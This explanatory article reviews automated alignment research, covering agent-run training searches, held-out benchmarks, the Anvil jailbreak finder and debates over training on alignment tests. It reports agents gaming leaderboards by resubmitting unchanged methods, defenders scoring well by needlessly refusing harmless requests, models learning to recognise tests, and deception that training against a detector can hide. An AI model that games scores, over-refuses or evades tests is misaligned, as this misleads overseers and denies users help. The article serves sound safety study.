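The curve of best scores is also a poor guide to when to stop, because it climbs quickly and then flattens even when nothing is improving. If all versions are equally good, the *n*th has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new record. On average, the first ten versions would set about three records, and versions 141 to 150 would set 0.07.

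### A3 and the test it writes for itself

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that repairs one failure at a time, starting from a single example. The agent generates hypotheses about what other kinds of request might trigger the same failure. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless counterparts. Ten iterations produce 50 to 60 hypotheses. The agent then adjusts the training settings and data mixture over up to 30 iterations.

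A3 uses 70% of its data for training, 20% for validation (choosing between versions) and 10% for a final test. The training and validation requests come from the same hypotheses, so validation can show only whether the defender has memorised particular requests. The final test uses separate hypotheses, which the agent picks because they differ from the rest, for example by being the most complicated.

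The agent looks for the version that refuses the fewest harmless requests, among those that have a failure rate below 5% and lose at most 1% on capability benchmarks. Setting separate limits is safer than using a single combined score, because a very low failure rate cannot make up for a large loss of ability. But there is no limit on refusals, so if only one version meets both conditions, the agent chooses it however many harmless requests it refuses.

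In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, A3 reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) to 5.3% on the final test, with 1.1% false positives. That is just above the 5% target, but the final test holds only about 110 harmful requests, so chance could move the result by two points either way. On an external benchmark, sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%, still far above 5%. The two tests may define sycophancy differently. A3 also wrote its own final test, and requests from one generator may resemble each other more than they resemble requests from other sources.

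The capability limit mattered most with a Llama model. Training settings that worked for Qwen reduced the Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 46% to 12%. To avoid this, the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training mixture, and the sycophancy rate fell by little more than two points. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing safety data into a model's general training instead of adding it afterwards.

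### A search over training methods

A3 mostly adjusts a fixed recipe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, let agents invent the recipe as well. They studied ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The defenders were open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the search ran as follows:

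1. Four agents survey the literature and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five research agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, read the guide and all results so far. Each agent proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or imitate a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the defender for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
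5. A separate program scores the trained defender and posts the result to a leaderboard that all five agents can read.

Each agent worked until it had used 48 hours or its performance levelled off.

The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark,

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%. If the defender fails to improve on even one benchmark, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore gains little by perfecting one benchmark and neglecting another.

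For all ten failures, scores rose as the search went on. The agents' methods also grew more complicated, but the complicated methods did no better than simpler ones from the same stage of a search. The agents mostly settled on one approach per failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods retrained the defender on its own non-sycophantic answers.

In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave some teams five different human ideas to start from. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, the methods were only as varied as an even mix of about 1.3 families, out of a possible eight. Attackers in safety-training loops narrow similarly. In Chen and colleagues' work, though, scores kept rising, and across the ten failures the breadth of the agents' ideas did not correlate with their performance, so a narrow search was not necessarily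 stuck.

### Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark completely from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained defender on this benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which turned it into a validation set. They ran the final test of the chosen methods with Petri, an automated auditor that invents new scenarios and holds conversations of one, three or five turns with the defender. The chosen methods made the defender safer for almost every failure and conversation length. They also improved held-out results on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

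Chen and colleagues took methods from different positions on the leaderboard and ran 100 audits of each to see how closely the leaderboard tracked the audits. The audit score runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

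Methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved almost all of the improvement. For deception, the top method did no better than the middle one. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or such small defenders, trained for half an hour, may have been near their limit. Returns may also diminish steadily, with four methods per failure being too few to show it. In each case, a team that audited a few methods during the search could have noticed that leaderboard scores were rising faster than safety, and then added new benchmarks or stopped.

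Gains shrank much more on unseen benchmarks when agents had only one benchmark to optimise. One team closed 70.9% of the gap on a prompt-injection benchmark, but the same method closed only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark and made the defender worse on another (−11.9%). Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark and scored 453 methods between them. Every team did well on its own benchmark, but the average change on the unseen ones was close to zero.

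Those teams also found a familiar shortcut, which was to refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that the experimenters rejected for over-refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. One defender complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the separate check on refusals, the rejected methods would have ranked first.

### A capability check that was easy to pass

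In the main experiment, the evaluator disqualified a method if the defender became significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each test had 200 or 300 questions, so a score usually had to fall by 11 to 13 points to disqualify a method. The winning methods for all ten failures passed, although each lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

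The weakness of this rule is that a method passes unless the test detects harm, so a smaller test is easier to pass. A stricter rule would accept a method only if the test showed that any drop in score was below a set limit, such as three points. That would take many more questions, but the agents could run a quick check on every method and the team could run the longer test on a few finalists.

A later review of the agents' transcripts found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Scoring resubmissions on new questions, or averaging all of a method's scores, would remove the incentive to resubmit unchanged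 methods.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. The recruits wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The experimenters then trained defenders according to the proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

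The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150 scores per failure, so it was partly luck. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human proposals. The result is stronger evidence that fast feedback helps than that agents have better ideas. The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

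In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on the Petri alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But it was optimising for the Petri score, which the main experiment had kept as an outside test, so the 65% is not an independent test result.

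### Anvil and the Blue-teaming experiment

Agents are also getting faster at finding failures. In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, a Claude-based system that searches for ways around its models' safeguards. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology comparisons and matched them in the other. In a test of whether models leak their private reasoning, Anvil found a substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

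These figures measure attack performance, not whether a repair is good enough. But an attacker this fast could make it practical to test every frozen version of a defender, as long as the team reserved a different attacker for the final decision.

Anvil inspired a small experiment that shows how an acceptance rule can fail at the last step. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) started with a copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. They gave an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to make the model safe again. The agent wrote example conversations and trained a series of candidates, each starting from the altered model.

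The agent could test candidates as often as it liked on 338 development questions. Another 337 questions stayed hidden until it had committed to a final candidate. A combined score rewarded avoiding harmful help, avoiding needless refusals, giving valid reasons, helping within permitted limits and choosing the right kind of response. Skye and Eam also set limits that applied regardless of score. A candidate could not give more harmful help than the altered model, produce more harmful content than that model on a chosen group of questions, or have a refusal rate on harmless requests more than five percentage points higher.

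The agent chose candidate 53, which had met all the limits on the development questions. An automatic judge graded every hidden question three times:

| Result on the hidden questions | Official Gemma | Altered model | Candidate 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Judgments of harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Judgments of needless refusal | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

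A team that planned to stop when the combined score passed the official model's would have accepted candidate 53, which scored almost 14 points higher. The team would have missed a 7.2-point rise in needless refusals, which exceeded the five-point limit. The combined score included refusals, but gains in other parts outweighed them. If its five parts had equal weight, a seven-point fall in one would lower the combined score by only 1.4 points.

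How the candidate was selected may explain why it passed on one set of questions and failed on the other. Refusing more often is an easy way to avoid giving harmful help, so the best-scoring candidates are likely to be close to the refusal limit. Some of them stay within the limit only by chance and exceed it on new questions. A stricter limit during development, such as three points, would leave a margin for this variation.

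The breach of the five-point limit is uncertain. The 348 judgments cover only 116 harmless questions, so the standard error is about two points and the true increase in refusals could be below five. The result also depends on the baseline. The altered model never refused a harmless question, so using it as the baseline made the limit as strict as possible. Measured against the official model, the increase is 4.9 points, just inside the limit. Neither point justifies waiving the rule after seeing the result, because a team that can choose its baseline afterwards could excuse almost any breach.

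The safety result also has limits. The 663 judgments cover 221 harmful questions. One failure in 221 independent questions gives a 95% upper bound of 2.1% on the failure rate, three times the bound for one failure in 663. The hidden questions came from the same two benchmarks as the development questions, and no attacker adapted their attacks to the finished model.

### Whether to train on alignment tests

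Skye and Eam cite *Alignment train-test splits should be sacred*, a LessWrong essay by the user dragonover, for the principle that evaluations should differ genuinely from the training techniques. Apart from the risk of memorised questions, a model, or an agent designing one, may find a way to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example of the difference between validating against a detector and training against one. Suppose that 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that any misaligned model that fails would pass after a tiny change. If developers penalise failure during training, the training can make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned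 stays at about 10%.

Suppose the developers train without the test, apply it once at the end and discard any model that fails. Of their attempts, 9% are aligned and pass (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are misaligned and pass (0.9 × 0.1), so half of the passing models are aligned. Requiring models to pass a second unused test of the same quality would raise that to 90%, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's.

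An agent's search falls between these two cases. The 50% figure holds for any number of attempts if the agent tries unrelated ideas and tests each one once. But an agent that studies each failure and adjusts its next attempt may eventually find the same tiny change that training would have found. Keeping the test questions secret slows this down but does not prevent it, because the agent can also learn from its scores.

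The strongest argument against keeping a test out of training is that known failures go unfixed. If a test reveals that a model lies to its users, it would be perverse to release the model unrepaired to protect the test. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for training directly on the behaviour that matters, which should make good behaviour more robust, instead of training on unimportant cases and hoping that the lesson carries over to important ones. A commenter objected that Anthropic seemed to have done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at recognising tests. The author conceded the point and called it bad news for alignment in general. Another commenter thought the held-out test was "the whole hard part".

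Developers can meet much of this objection by writing new training examples of the failure, retiring the test that revealed it and keeping a different test for the final decision. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they told their agents which behaviour to fix but hid the questions, and hid one benchmark altogether. The approach requires a supply of new tests and works best for failures that are easy to see. When a model can hide the failure, as with deception, training against the test may remove only the visible signs, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did. The case for leaving some tests unused is therefore strongest for failures a model can hide. It doesn't hold for a jailbreak that yields weapon instructions, because leaving the jailbreak open would do more harm than losing one test.

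Keeping a test unused is also hard. Test descriptions end up on the web, and models learn from web text. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering details of specific evaluations out of that text. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model's training data overlaps with a test. *Position*, a paper urging developers to report this overlap, examined 30 language models and found that only nine had either such a report or open training data that allowed a check.

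### Research with no reliable score

All of these searches need a score to optimize, and some need it quickly. Chen and colleagues could score a method after half an hour of training, but they expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would allow far fewer attempts. Much safety research has no trustworthy score. For example, no benchmark can yet evaluate a new theory of how deception arises or a plan for supervising models more capable than people.

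One substitute is to ask a model which of two research proposals is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark called *TASTE* to test this. Experienced safety researchers scored pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Even on these, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer only 77% of the time. The best model they report, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs the standard error is about five points, so the model was only about two standard errors above chance.

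Suppose an agent repeatedly revises a research plan, half of its revisions are improvements, and it keeps those that a judge prefers. If the judge is right 60% of the time, ten accepted revisions would contain six improvements and four mistakes on average. At 77%, they would contain about eight improvements and two mistakes. Either way, the record would look like steady progress because the judge approved all ten. If the judge's errors were systematic, the agent could also learn to exploit them.

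A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise both figures. But agreement with experts is a proxy, because experts can prefer a proposal that later fails, and it may take years to find out.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters even if the agents are honest. Developers will know they have failed if automated research finds no way to align the next model, but they will believe they have succeeded if the research contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. When a search stops because its judge is satisfied, developers cannot tell from that whether they have succeeded.
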